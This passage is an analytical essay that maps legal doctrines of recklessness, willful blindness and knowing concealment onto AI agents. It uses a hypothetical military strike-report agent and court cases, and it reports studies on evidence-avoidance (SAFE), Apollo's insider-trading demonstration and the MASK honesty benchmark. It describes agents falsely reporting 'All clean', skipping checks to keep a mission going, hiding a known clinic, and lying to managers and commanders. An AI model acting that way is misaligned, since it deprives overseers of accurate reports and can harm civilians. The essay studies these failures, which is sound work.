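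In other cases, the agent ran a check but claimed too much for it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program to check code for errors but kept only one line of the output, which showed only that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates results that an agent invented from real results that it attached to the wrong experiment. It is hard to explain an invented number as an honest mistake, but carelessness could easily account for a misplaced one.

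The same differences matter if the strike agent adds "checked against the no-strike list" to its report. It may have searched an incomplete list that the tool presented as complete, or read the entry for the wrong building. If it ran no search and wrote the phrase because finished reports usually contain it, that would be indifference. If it skipped the search to avoid an unwelcome result, the case belongs with version D.

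### Whether every "no" takes a known risk

A language model produces its words from probabilities, so a critic could say that it always acts under a known risk of error. Every false entry would then be reckless, and the category would be useless.

However, a model may be uncertain about a word without being uncertain about the fact it reports. It may be unsure whether to write "no" or "none" while having no doubt about the building. A general awareness of being fallible is also not enough for recklessness. Every officer who signs a report knows that people make mistakes, but he is reckless only if he is aware of a substantial risk in the case in front of him. Even a specific risk can be justifiable. At the costs assumed earlier, an agent that puts the chance of a violation at 1 per cent is right to write "no", and it was not reckless even if that entry turns out to be false.

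The objection is stronger when someone has measured the error rate. Suppose tests show that 5 per cent of an agent's "no" entries are wrong, and nothing in the reports distinguishes the wrong ones. Since 5 per cent is above 1/51, somebody should review every "no". If the agent doesn't know about the tests, its individual entries can still be honest. But a commander who has read the results and accepts the entries without review is knowingly taking the risk himself.

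## Willful blindness: suspecting the truth and not looking

An agent that suspects its report is wrong can often check. In version D, the agent skipped a quick database query because confirming a likely clinic would have halted the mission. A person who does this can truthfully say he never knew for certain, but most courts do not accept that as a defence to a crime that requires knowledge. They call his state of mind willful blindness, and judges have treated it much like knowledge since English cases of the 1860s.

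But almost everyone leaves some suspicions unchecked, and a doctrine that covered all of them would treat ordinary carelessness as knowledge. American judges have therefore argued about what else a person must think or do to count as willfully blind.

### A car with a secret compartment

In a Tijuana bar in the 1970s, a man named Jewell and a friend met a stranger who called himself Ray. By their account, Ray offered to sell them marijuana and, when they declined, offered $100 to anyone who would drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it didn't sound right to him, but Jewell took the job. At the border, customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat.

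Jewell said he had not known about the marijuana. According to a drug enforcement agent, he admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car, and said he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He saw an empty space in the trunk that he could not explain, but he did not investigate it. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

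In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the defendant's conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. It also feared that drug couriers would make sure never to look if ignorance protected them.

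Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, objected in dissent that the jury did not have to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability of drugs. A child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may intend to take it home unopened, but he is innocent unless he has reason to think there are drugs inside. Kennedy also objected that the judge did not tell the jury to acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs in the car. His most basic objection was that the statute required knowledge, and a court cannot substitute another state of mind just because it seems equally bad.

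The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now includes much of what Kennedy wanted. To find knowledge on this basis, jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was merely careless. The instruction follows *United States v. Heredia* (2007), in which the court reaffirmed the doctrine and held that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence.

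### Whether looking away takes an act

Nicholas Janis, a gambler, co-owned a house near Chicago and rented it to a member of a gambling ring, which used it to take bets by telephone. At his trial for aiding the business, the jury heard the usual instruction on willful blindness, which lawyers call the ostrich instruction. Prosecutors defended the instruction on appeal by noting that the house was just off his route to work and that he had never driven past to see what his tenants were doing.

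In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), Judge Richard Posner held that this was not enough. Ostriches are popularly believed to bury their heads to avoid seeing bad things, and he wrote that they "are not merely careless birds." Janis had shown no curiosity, but he had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. The case would have been different if he had taken a detour from his usual route to avoid seeing the house. The court ordered a new trial.

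Posner accepted that avoidance could also be purely mental, as when someone makes himself suppress his normal curiosity. Later judges have sometimes required less. In a ruling published by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2012), a woman in a fraudulent business said she had simply followed orders. The judges thought a reasonable jury could find deliberate avoidance from her failure to ask questions, given what she already knew.

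On Posner's view, an agent that merely doesn't run a query resembles Janis. An agent that removed medical sites from its search terms, switched off an alert, or told a subagent not to mention protected buildings would resemble the driver who takes a detour.

An agent's logs can show something comparable to a person suppressing their curiosity. Suppose an agent queried the site database before each of its last forty reports, but skipped the query the one time a clinic seemed likely. That departure from its routine needs an explanation. An agent that has never run the query may simply have poor habits.

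### The Supreme Court's two requirements

The leading American decision on willful blindness is a civil case about deep fryers, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, full text on FindLaw). SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a fryer whose outer surfaces stay cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version in the United States, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer did not find the patent.

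A lower court had ruled for SEB because Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court upheld the result but rejected the reasoning, because disregarding a known risk is only recklessness. Willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Pentalpha met both requirements. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, could see no motive for withholding the information from the lawyer other than to be able to claim plausible deniability.

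The words "deliberate actions" seem to support Posner. But the Court said the appeals courts already agreed on its two requirements, and one of the decisions it cited counted intentionally failing to investigate as deliberate ignorance. So it remains arguable whether deciding not to run a query is a deliberate action or only an omission.

Pentalpha's treatment of its lawyer is easier to classify, and an agent could do the same thing. Suppose the strike agent queries a second model about whether the target is lawful, describes the building as a walled compound with an armed man at the door, and gets the answer that it probably is. If the agent left out the signs of a clinic in order to get that answer, it took an active step, and the approval is worth as little as the letter from Pentalpha's lawyer.

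### The Code's shorter test

The high-probability rule in section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* does not require a person to avoid learning the truth. An officer who thinks the building is very likely a clinic and doesn't check because he is in a hurry counts as knowing under the Code, but he isn't willfully blind under *Global-Tech* because he did nothing to avoid finding out. Kennedy preferred the Code's rule because it defines knowledge instead of replacing it.

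The rule applies only to facts that already exist. The drafters' comment, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in Jewell's case, excludes the results of a person's conduct because they haven't happened yet when he acts. In version D, the rule therefore covers the clinic but not the patients' deaths. The agent knowingly caused the deaths only if it was aware that they were practically certain. If it thought the clinic was probably closed at that hour, it may have been only reckless about them.

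The criminal law scholar Rollin Perkins also pointed out a gap in the Code. A man who buys goods after a warning that they may be stolen, and who deliberately avoids finding out and forms no belief either way, is not aware of a high probability that they are stolen. A language model could easily be in the same position. If an agent never estimates what the building is, it cannot be aware of a high probability that it is a clinic.

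### Whether the willfully blind are as guilty as those who know

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that willfully blind people are as culpable as people who know. Legal philosophers have disputed this for decades.

In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy compared two defence lawyers. One puts her client on the stand knowing that he will falsely deny being the shooter. The other lets her client make the same denial but deliberately avoids finding out whether it is true. Both may help a guilty man lie, yet many people would blame the second lawyer less. She can argue that her job is to present her client's account, and that she could not defend her clients if she investigated them like a detective. If she has a good reason for staying ignorant, her ignorance is at least partly excusable.

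In a 1999 article on contrived ignorance, David Luban distinguished the fox from the ostrich. An executive is a fox if he orders his staff to keep bad news out of their reports so that he can continue a dangerous practice and later deny having known about it. He would have continued even if he had known. He differs from an executive who reads the reports only in having prepared a defence in advance, which hardly makes him less guilty. The ostrich looks away because the truth would force a hard choice, and might have done the right thing after learning it.

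Robin Charlow argued in 1992 that deliberate ignorance is not always as blameworthy as knowledge, and that courts should define it narrowly. Two years later, Douglas Husak and Craig Callender objected that even if a willfully ignorant person deserves the same punishment as someone who knows, a statute that punishes "knowing" conduct does not cover him. People are entitled, they argued, to be judged by the words of the statute. A legislature could answer this objection by amending the law, but it could not answer Charlow's as easily.

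Alexander Sarch, who with Ryan Abbott argued against punishing AI systems, defends a limited form of the equality claim. He holds that willfully ignorant wrongdoing is as bad as knowing wrongdoing only when the person breached a sufficiently serious duty to inform himself before acting. This explains both examples, since the executive had a strong duty to learn whether his practice was killing people, while the lawyer has little or no duty to investigate her own client. Version D would also be judged severely on this account, because few duties to check are stronger than the duty to find out whether a target is a clinic.

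With people, nobody can establish what the ostrich would have done after learning the truth, but an investigator can rerun an agent with the query result in its context. If the agent then stops the strike, making the query automatic will solve the problem. If it goes ahead anyway, it resembles Luban's fox, and an automatic query would only mean that it acts with knowledge instead of willful blindness.

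### Four conditions for an agent

The legal tests suggest four conditions for calling an agent willfully blind to a fact:

1. It treats the fact as highly probable.
2. A cheap and reliable check is available to it.
3. It does not run the check.
4. It refrains because of what the check would show.

The first condition comes directly from *Global-Tech*. The third and fourth split the Court's second requirement into a part that investigators can read in a log and a part they have to infer. American courts don't require the second condition as a separate element, but it matters as evidence, because an agent has an ordinary reason to skip a check that takes an hour or gives the wrong answer half the time.

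The fourth condition needs care when applied to agents. The English scholar Glanville Williams, whom both the Jewell majority and the Supreme Court cited, thought willful blindness required wanting to be able to deny knowledge later. That motive fits an agent badly because an agent does not face trial. Wanting the mission to continue fits better, and the Supreme Court's wording is broad enough to include it.

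Agents can also have more than one reason for not checking, such as saving time and continuing the mission. The instruction in Jewell's trial required the desire for ignorance to be the only cause, which would excuse anyone who also wanted to save time. A more workable standard is whether the agent would have run the query if its result could not have stopped the mission.

Version D meets all four conditions. The table compares it with version C and with an agent that skipped the same query only to save time.

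| Condition | Version C, 20 per cent | Version D, skipped query | Version D, but skipped to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a clinic as highly probable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap, reliable check available | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Does not run it | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Refrains because of the likely answer | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Result | Recklessness | Willful blindness | Recklessness under *Global-Tech*, knowledge under the Code |

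The first condition separates version C from version D. If the agent in version C had the same database and avoided it for the same reason, its conduct would look worse, but it would still count as reckless rather than willfully blind, because 20 per cent is not a high probability.

The probability an agent assigns to a clinic depends partly on how much it has already read. An agent that stops reading at the first sign of a clinic may never get past 20 per cent, while a more diligent one reaches 80 per cent before it stops. The doctrine therefore treats the more diligent agent as the worse one. For related reasons, Husak and Callender doubted that a high probability should be necessary. But if a lower probability were enough, an agent would have to check every 20 per cent suspicion and might never finish a report.

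### Measuring how easy it was to look

The second condition is the easiest to put into numbers. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a measure of what a company could have found out with its own information systems, including AI. Each way of checking a fact gets the score

s = (1 / (1 + T/τ)) × (1 − e).

T is the expected time or other cost of the check, and τ is a reference time for the setting. The total error e combines the chances of failing to find the right record (e₁), misstating it in generated text (e₂) and wrongly verifying it (e₃):

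e = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃).

The company's overall score for a fact is the score of its best available check. A score near 1 means the answer was almost free and almost certainly right.

Suppose the strike agent's query takes 2 seconds against a reference time of 60 seconds, involves no generated text and misses 2 per cent of sites, and the verification step fails 1 per cent of the time. The total error is about 3 per cent, and the query scores 0.94. Sending a drone for forty minutes with the same error rate scores 0.02. If the unit had an hour to spare and set the reference time to match, the drone would score 0.58. The choice of reference time therefore largely determines whether failing to send the drone looks inexcusable.

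Perrier treats a score near 1 as evidence of willful blindness when a company deliberately does not run the check. In one example, a regulator has warned a bank about transactions that suggest sanctions evasion. A compliance officer could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the team to run no new screens until the next audit. The score shows only that the search would have been easy, so the evidence of deliberate avoidance is the manager's instruction.

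The score cannot distinguish the versions of the strike report. The same query may also have been available in version A, where the agent suspected nothing, and in version C. If so, both would score 0.94, the same as version D. Perrier describes awareness and avoidance but gives no measure for either.

The accompanying simulation doesn't fill that gap. It compared two imaginary firms searching 62 documents, one by keyword and the other with a language model. On the task labelled wilful blindness, the keyword search scored 0 and the language model 0.83. Nobody in the simulation suspected anything or avoided looking, so the result shows only that one search was better than the other. The paper is also a single-author preprint. Its formula is still useful for judging whether an excuse such as "there was no time to check" is credible.

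### Whether models look when they have the choice

The third and fourth conditions require evidence about behaviour. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) describes SAFE, a test that gave models the choice between inspecting safety evidence and going ahead without it.

In each scenario, the model is a professional who must decide whether to launch an AI system, such as an emergency triage assistant or a fraud detector. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and a cancelled launch earns nothing. Before deciding, the model can inspect the evidence or skip it and launch at once. If it inspects the evidence, it learns of a problem and chooses whether to halt, proceed, or proceed with a partial fix.

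Tafveez tested four models on 900 scenarios, running each model five times per scenario. The scenarios covered every combination of five fields of work, three stated probabilities of a problem (10, 40 and 70 per cent), four levels of severity, five levels of inspection cost and three ways of presenting the evidence. When the prompt directly offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 68.4 per cent and o3 in 48.3 per cent.

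The severity of a possible problem affected inspection rates much more than its probability did. As severity went from negligible to high, o3's inspection rate rose from 15 to 89 per cent and Sonnet's from 51 to 98. As probability went from 10 to 70 per cent, the rate rose from 40 to 53 per cent for o3, from 60 to 81 for Sonnet and from 60 to 74 for GPT-5.5.

Judging by the payoffs, the probability of a problem should have mattered more. If every problem would make the launch fail, and the model halts whenever it finds one, the expected gain from inspecting is 150 points times the probability of a problem, minus the points lost by inspecting.

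| Chance of a problem | Gain before the cost of inspection | Inspection costs worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 0, 10 |
| 40% | 60 points | 0, 10, 30 (60 breaks even) |
| 70% | 105 points | 0, 10, 30, 60 |

A minor problem might not ruin a launch, so the table overstates the gain in mild cases. Even so, a sevenfold rise in probability should have changed decisions more than it did. An agent like the one in version D may therefore be only slightly more likely to look as its suspicion of a clinic grows, but much more likely to look if it is reminded how bad hitting one would be.

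Models that looked at the evidence usually acted properly on it. When the problem they found called for a halt, both Claude models halted every time, GPT-5.5 halted in 93.8 per cent of cases and o3 halted in 88.0 per cent. Under Luban's distinction, a model that skips the evidence but would have halted on seeing it is closer to an ostrich than to a fox.

### What deters them from looking

A model may skip evidence to save points or to avoid learning what it shows. Only the second reason can satisfy the fourth condition. To separate the two, Tafveez ran a further experiment on 50 selected scenarios. Inspecting the evidence deducted either no points or 60. Tafveez told the model in some prompts that finding a problem created no duties, and in others that it would have to fix any problem it found, with or without a warning that this might delay or cancel the launch.

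| Model | Free, no duty | 60 points, no duty | Free, duty to fix, launch may be delayed or cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |

The warning that the launch could be delayed or cancelled was the main deterrent for all four models. When Tafveez removed it, the duty to fix had little effect by itself. Models that could freely inspect the evidence and faced only that duty did so in 86 per cent of cases for o3 and 96 per cent for Sonnet. For o3, the duty alone therefore lowered the inspection rate by 14 percentage points, and the threat to the launch lowered it by another 46.

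When inspection meant losing 60 points, adding a duty even made some models inspect more often. GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33 to 47 per cent and Opus's from 72 to 92. Mentioning a duty may have made inspection seem like a required procedure. Similarly, in the main test, every model except o3 began inspecting almost every time when the prompt said that merely asking for the report would start a mandatory review that might cancel the project.

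In cases where a model had skipped the evidence, Tafveez also changed one feature at a time. Removing the cost made the models inspect the evidence in 91 to 100 per cent of these cases. Removing the obligation changed none of GPT-5.5's 23 decisions, 8 per cent of Sonnet's and 64 per cent of o3's. Opus had no eligible cases because it had never skipped the evidence under those conditions.

Tafveez reads these results as weakening the idea that models avoid evidence in order to stay ignorant, with o3 a partial exception. That is fair if staying ignorant means avoiding the burden of a duty, but the agent in version D skipped its query because the answer would have stopped the mission, which is very similar to a threat to cancel a launch. When looking was no burden but a discovery could cancel the launch, o3 looked 40 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when a discovery had no such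 consequence. In legal terms, that difference is evidence for the fourth condition.

It falls short of willful blindness because the scenarios rarely met the first condition. The highest stated probability of a problem was 70 per cent, and in many scenarios it was 10 or 40. A model that doesn't check the evidence when the stated probability is 10 per cent is taking a risk, whatever its reason for not checking.

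No model explained a skip by saying it was better off not knowing. A second AI model classified the explanations and found cost-benefit calculations in at least 99 per cent of the skips. However, the label for deliberate ignorance was strict, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

SAFE has other limits. It is a preprint by one author, the stakes are points in a game, and none of the scenarios is military. Each prompt states the cost and the probability and offers inspection as an option, whereas the strike agent would have to notice that a query was worth running. Tafveez chose the scenarios for the cost and duty experiment partly because models had inspected less in them before, so the percentages don't estimate how often models inspect in general.

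### People who would rather not know

People avoid information even when it is free. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published an experiment in 2007 in which one participant, the dictator, divided money with a stranger. In the basic game, the dictator could either take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or choose $5 each. Of the 19 dictators, 14 chose the equal split.

In another version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not know what the stranger would get. The payments might be the same as before, or the stranger's two amounts might be swapped, so that A was better for both. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 dictators, 44 per cent did not click. In the pairs where the payments were the same as in the basic game, only 38 per cent of dictators chose the equal split.

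Many of the dictators apparently wanted to take the larger amount without seeing themselves as selfish. Most would have taken the $6 in the basic game if they had cared only about money, and they would have clicked if they had cared consistently about the stranger. The groups were small, but later experiments have found the same pattern many times.

All four models in SAFE inspected every time when the evidence was free and created no duties, but they had a reason to look that the dictators lacked. A failed launch lost them 150 points, so they were protecting their own score. A dictator gained nothing for himself by clicking, because the information concerned only the stranger. It would therefore be unfair to the people to conclude that the models did better. The strike agent is closer to the dictator if its instructions reward completed missions and the patients would suffer from its ignorance.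 A fairer test would offer a model free information that could benefit only someone else, and would give the model a higher score if it never looked.

Zachary Grossman later found that fewer dictators stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance than when they could leave the button alone. A targeting cell could apply this by running the query before every report unless the agent cancels it and records a reason. The agent could then avoid the answer only by taking the kind of deliberate action that Posner was looking for, and the log would record it.

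## Knowing concealment: having the truth and hiding it

An agent that runs the query and learns that the building was a clinic can no longer be willfully blind to that fact. If it then writes "no" to keep the mission going, as in version E of the strike report, it hides something it knows. Concealment is the hardest category to prove because an investigator has to show both that the agent knew the truth and that it meant to hide it.

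### The parts of concealment

An agent conceals a fact when four things are true:

1. It knows the fact.
2. A duty or a question calls for the fact.
3. It does something, or leaves something undone, that keeps the fact from the person who should have it.
4. It does so in order to keep the fact from that person.

An agent that doesn't know about the clinic may be mistaken or reckless, but it isn't concealing anything. An agent that knows about the clinic and leaves it out of an answer about fuel isn't concealing it either, because neither the question nor any duty called for mentioning it. If the commander has already seen hospital beds on a live video feed, an agent that falsely answers "no" has only attempted concealment.

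Concealment requires the purpose of keeping someone unaware, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the report has a remarks field of 200 characters, and the agent fills it with the ammunition count and the damage to a nearby road. The agent knows about the clinic but leaves it out, and the commander stays unaware of it. If the agent would have written the same remarks even had the commander been certain to stay unaware whatever it wrote, then under Ward and colleagues' definition it did not intend his ignorance. It did its job badly, perhaps very badly, but did not hide the clinic.

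Since Directive 2311.01 binds only people, an agent's duty must come from its instructions or from the form. In version E, the form includes a yes-or-no question for the agent to answer. If the agent sees hospital beds after filing the form, and its only instruction is to "complete every field", it breaks no instruction by keeping quiet. An added instruction to report any sign of a protected site, whenever the agent sees one, would remove that excuse.

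### Lies, misleading truths and silence

A person can conceal a fact by lying, by misleading someone with true statements, or by saying nothing. The "no" in version E is a lie, because the agent believes it to be false and wants the reader to accept it as true. The agent could instead have misled the reader with a true statement, such as "the site list shows a storage depot", knowing that the list is wrong and expecting the reader to rely on it. It could also have said nothing by leaving the entry blank.

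The law is hardest on lies. In the 1960s, the film producer Samuel Bronston testified about his bankrupt company's finances. When a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston answered that the company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had a personal Swiss account for nearly five years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true. The Court thought it was the lawyer's job to notice that Bronston had not answered the question and to ask again.

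That reasoning depends on someone being there to ask again, and nobody questions a strike report as it comes in. An automatic checker that compares each sentence with the agent's log would also catch the false "no" but pass the sentence about the site list, because the list does show a depot.

When someone has a duty to speak, the duty determines which mental state makes silence an offence. Under Article 94 in the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's rules for courts-martial, a service member commits an offence if he knows, or has reason to believe, that a mutiny is taking place and fails to take all reasonable means to inform his superiors, even if he doesn't want to hide it. But under military law, someone who knows that another person has committed a serious offence is guilty of misprision, the crime of covering it up, only if he takes some positive step to conceal it, such as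 making a false entry in an account book.

### False official statements

The American military offence closest to version E is in Article 107 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for the armed forces. Prosecutors must prove that the accused signed an official document or made an official statement, that it was false, that he knew it was false at the time, and that he intended to deceive.

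The only mental elements are knowledge and the intent to deceive. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice explains that the accused must actually have known the statement was false, although circumstantial evidence can prove this. An honest belief that the statement was true is a defence. The falsehood doesn't have to concern anything important, and the accused doesn't have to expect any gain, but the importance of the matter or an expected gain can be evidence that he meant to deceive.

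Since 2019 the same article has also covered false swearing, which is making a false statement under oath. The United States Code's *Art. 107. False official statements; false swearing* (2021) requires only that the person "does not believe the statement to be true" for this offence, not that they know it is false or intend to deceive.

The table imagines a human officer in the agent's position, because the article does not apply to software.

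| Version | Knew the "no" was false | Intended to deceive | False official statement | False swearing, if under oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stale list | No | No | No | No |
| B, armed guard | No | No | No | No |
| C, 20 per cent | No | Possibly | No | Probably not, if he thought "no" was more likely true |
| D, skipped query | Arguable | Probably | Arguable | Yes |
| E, hidden clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

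Version D is arguable because the rule requires actual knowledge, and a court would have to decide whether willful blindness can substitute for it. False swearing does not raise this problem, because the test is whether the person believes his statement. An officer who thinks the building was very likely a clinic does not believe his own "no", whether or not he has checked. Someone who fills in the form without forming any belief about the answer does not believe it either. A rule for AI agents that copied the wording on false swearing would therefore cover indifference as well as lying, and an investigator would not have to prove a purpose.

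### Hiding an honest mistake

In this variant of version E, the agent sees drone footage of hospital beds only after it has filed an honest report. When it writes "no" after seeing the footage, it is hiding an honest mistake.

| Time | What happens | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The aircraft destroys the building, which the agent's list shows as a depot | Mistake of fact |
| 14:10 | The agent files the report with "no" | The same mistake |
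| 15:00 | Drone footage shows hospital beds, and the agent identifies them | Knowledge begins |
| 15:20 | The agent leaves the report uncorrected so that the mission will continue | Concealment by silence, if it had a duty to correct |
| 16:00 | It tells the commander, "The 14:10 report recorded no violation" | Concealment by a misleading truth |
| 18:00 | The commander asks whether anything suggests a clinic, and it answers "no" | Concealment by a lie |

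If a human officer had done all this, he would not have committed the Article 107 offence until 18:00. His report at 14:10 was false, but he didn't know it when he signed it. At 15:20 he made no statement, and at 16:00 he made a true one. He might be guilty of dereliction of duty for those hours, but the false-statement rule would not cover most of the concealment.

Prosecutors often use a cover-up as evidence that the original act was guilty too. The inference is weak, because people also hide innocent mistakes to avoid blame. An agent might hide one because its training rewarded clean reports. The answer at 18:00 is a reason to recheck the log of what the agent had read by 14:00.

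Concealment can also do harm that the mistake did not. As long as the targeting cell doesn't know the list is out of date, it will keep using it, and the next site listed as a depot may be a school. If someone reports an honest mistake at 15:00, the list can be fixed.

### The Baghuz strike

The dispute over an American air strike near Baghuz, in eastern Syria, shows how hard it is to prove that people concealed the truth. On 18 March 2019 Islamic State fighters attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, an American partner, and a US ground commander authorised strikes to defend them. Common Dreams (2022) cites an initial battle assessment that about 70 people died. Most of the public first heard of the strike in November 2021, through a New York Times investigation. According to Human Rights Watch (2022), the newspaper found that the strike had killed dozens of civilians and that people within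 the Defense Department had taken a series of actions to cover up the extent of the harm.

Some of the allegations came from Eugene Tate, who had worked on the case for the department's inspector general. According to the Times, as quoted in Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*, Tate said that CENTCOM was slow to hand over evidence and that he could not find the drone footage from the task force that called in the strike.

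Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett. Army Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) notes that Garrett had led the Army's Central Command until ten days before the strike. His team examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video.

U.S. Army Forces Command's published *Executive Summary* (2022) separates the strike from the reporting. Garrett's conclusions about the strike are close to version A. He concluded that the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area and, through no fault of his own, had relied on data that was not fully accurate. Garrett found no violation of the law of war.

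He found failures in the reporting at several levels of command. The first assessment of the allegation's credibility and the formal investigation were both late. Nobody completed the administrative steps that would have closed the case and put it in the reports to Congress, and it was still open in May 2022. But he found no evidence that anyone had caused these failures maliciously or to conceal decisions or actions. He noted that someone had raised possible civilian casualties immediately after the strike, which started the investigation process.

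Tate rejected this account. In *US Military Clears Itself of Blame in Syria Strike* (2022), he says the people who worked on the case believed there had been no reporting, rather than late reporting.

Garrett's own findings largely support the first three parts of concealment. People in the military knew of the allegation, policy required them to assess and report it, and Congress did not receive it in the usual reports. Tate's reply doesn't settle whether there was a purpose to hide the allegation. Even a complete failure to report would be an omission, and overworked or careless staff can omit things without wanting to hide them. The missing footage would be stronger evidence of purpose if somebody had removed it, but militaries also lose footage by accident.

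Finding no evidence of a purpose also does not show that there was none. CIVIC (2022), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, objected that the full review was not public, so outsiders could not check how Garrett reached his conclusion. In a memo that VOA quotes, Austin conceded that the process had contributed to a perception that the department was not committed to transparency.

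The case involved many people at several commands. A court can sometimes combine what different employees knew, as in Bank of New England, but a series of missed deadlines does not establish a purpose to conceal unless somebody had that purpose. A targeting cell with several agents could raise the same problem if one agent delays a message, another shortens it and a third never opens it.

### The trading agent

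In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave an early demonstration of apparent concealment by a language model. They had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary firm in a simulation. The firm was under financial pressure, and they told the model that management did not approve of insider trading. The model then received a tip about an unannounced merger.

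In many runs, the model bought the shares. When it reported the trade to its manager, it usually left out the tip and gave another reason, such as market trends. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger in advance, the model often denied it.

Knowledge is the best-supported part of this example. The tip was in the text the model was given, and in its private reasoning the model often recognised it as inside information. The manager's question called for the truth, and the model's reply kept it from her. The evidence of purpose is the reasoning in which the model planned to hide the tip, assuming that this reasoning reflects what produced the report. Only reruns without the tip can test whether it caused the trade.

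The trading agent had knowingly broken a rule, so it had something to hide from the start, unlike the agent that learns about the clinic at 15:00. The experiment also uses variations of a single scenario. Scale Labs' *MASK* presents a broader test but describes its examples as limited.

### Lying under pressure

That broader test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), scores honesty separately from accuracy. A model is inaccurate if it believes something false, and it lies if its statement differs from what it believes. A model that mistakes the clinic for a depot and calls it a depot is therefore inaccurate but honest. Many older tests would mark the same answer as dishonest, and would rate a model as more honest merely because it knew more.

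The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. The model first gets a prompt that pressures it to state something false, for example in a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask it about the fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a program compares that belief with what the model wrote under pressure.

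Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The repeated neutral questions are good evidence of knowledge in this functional sense, and better than most trials have about a human defendant. But in about a quarter of the examples, the fact appears only in the prompt, and the benchmark counts the model as knowing it because it was there. The strike report belongs to this group, since the clinic is in a site file rather than in the model's general knowledge. An agent can overlook a line in a long file, so an investigator would have to test whether it knew about the clinic.

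Ren and colleagues assume throughout that the model's purpose is to mislead. They chose situations in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, but they did not check whether the model was aiming at that. Some prompts openly ask for a false statement, including about half of those that request disinformation. A model that complies may be following an instruction without any aim of its own, just as a clerk may type a statement he knows is false because his superior told him to.

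As a check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 per cent of the cases the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. This supports the scoring, but a model could also reread its answer and recognise a falsehood it had not noticed while writing.

The best scores rose quickly. On the leaderboard of Scale AI's *MASK* page, last updated in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.33 out of 100 for honesty, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning scored 72.27. These scores come from a private set of 500 examples. The improvement was not universal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scored 55.93.

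The benchmark is designed to measure lies and not silence, so its score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. That share includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses. A model can therefore score high without volunteering the truth. An agent that knew about the clinic and answered "I can't assess legal questions" would count as not lying, although it had kept the fact from the commander.

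Developers now use the test on newer models, with mixed results. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, reports that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, above the company's own limit of 50 per cent. xAI had already written in the model's documentation that the result was not a serious concern because the model was meant for programming agents rather than general conversation, but people who use such agents may also rely on their accounts of their own work.

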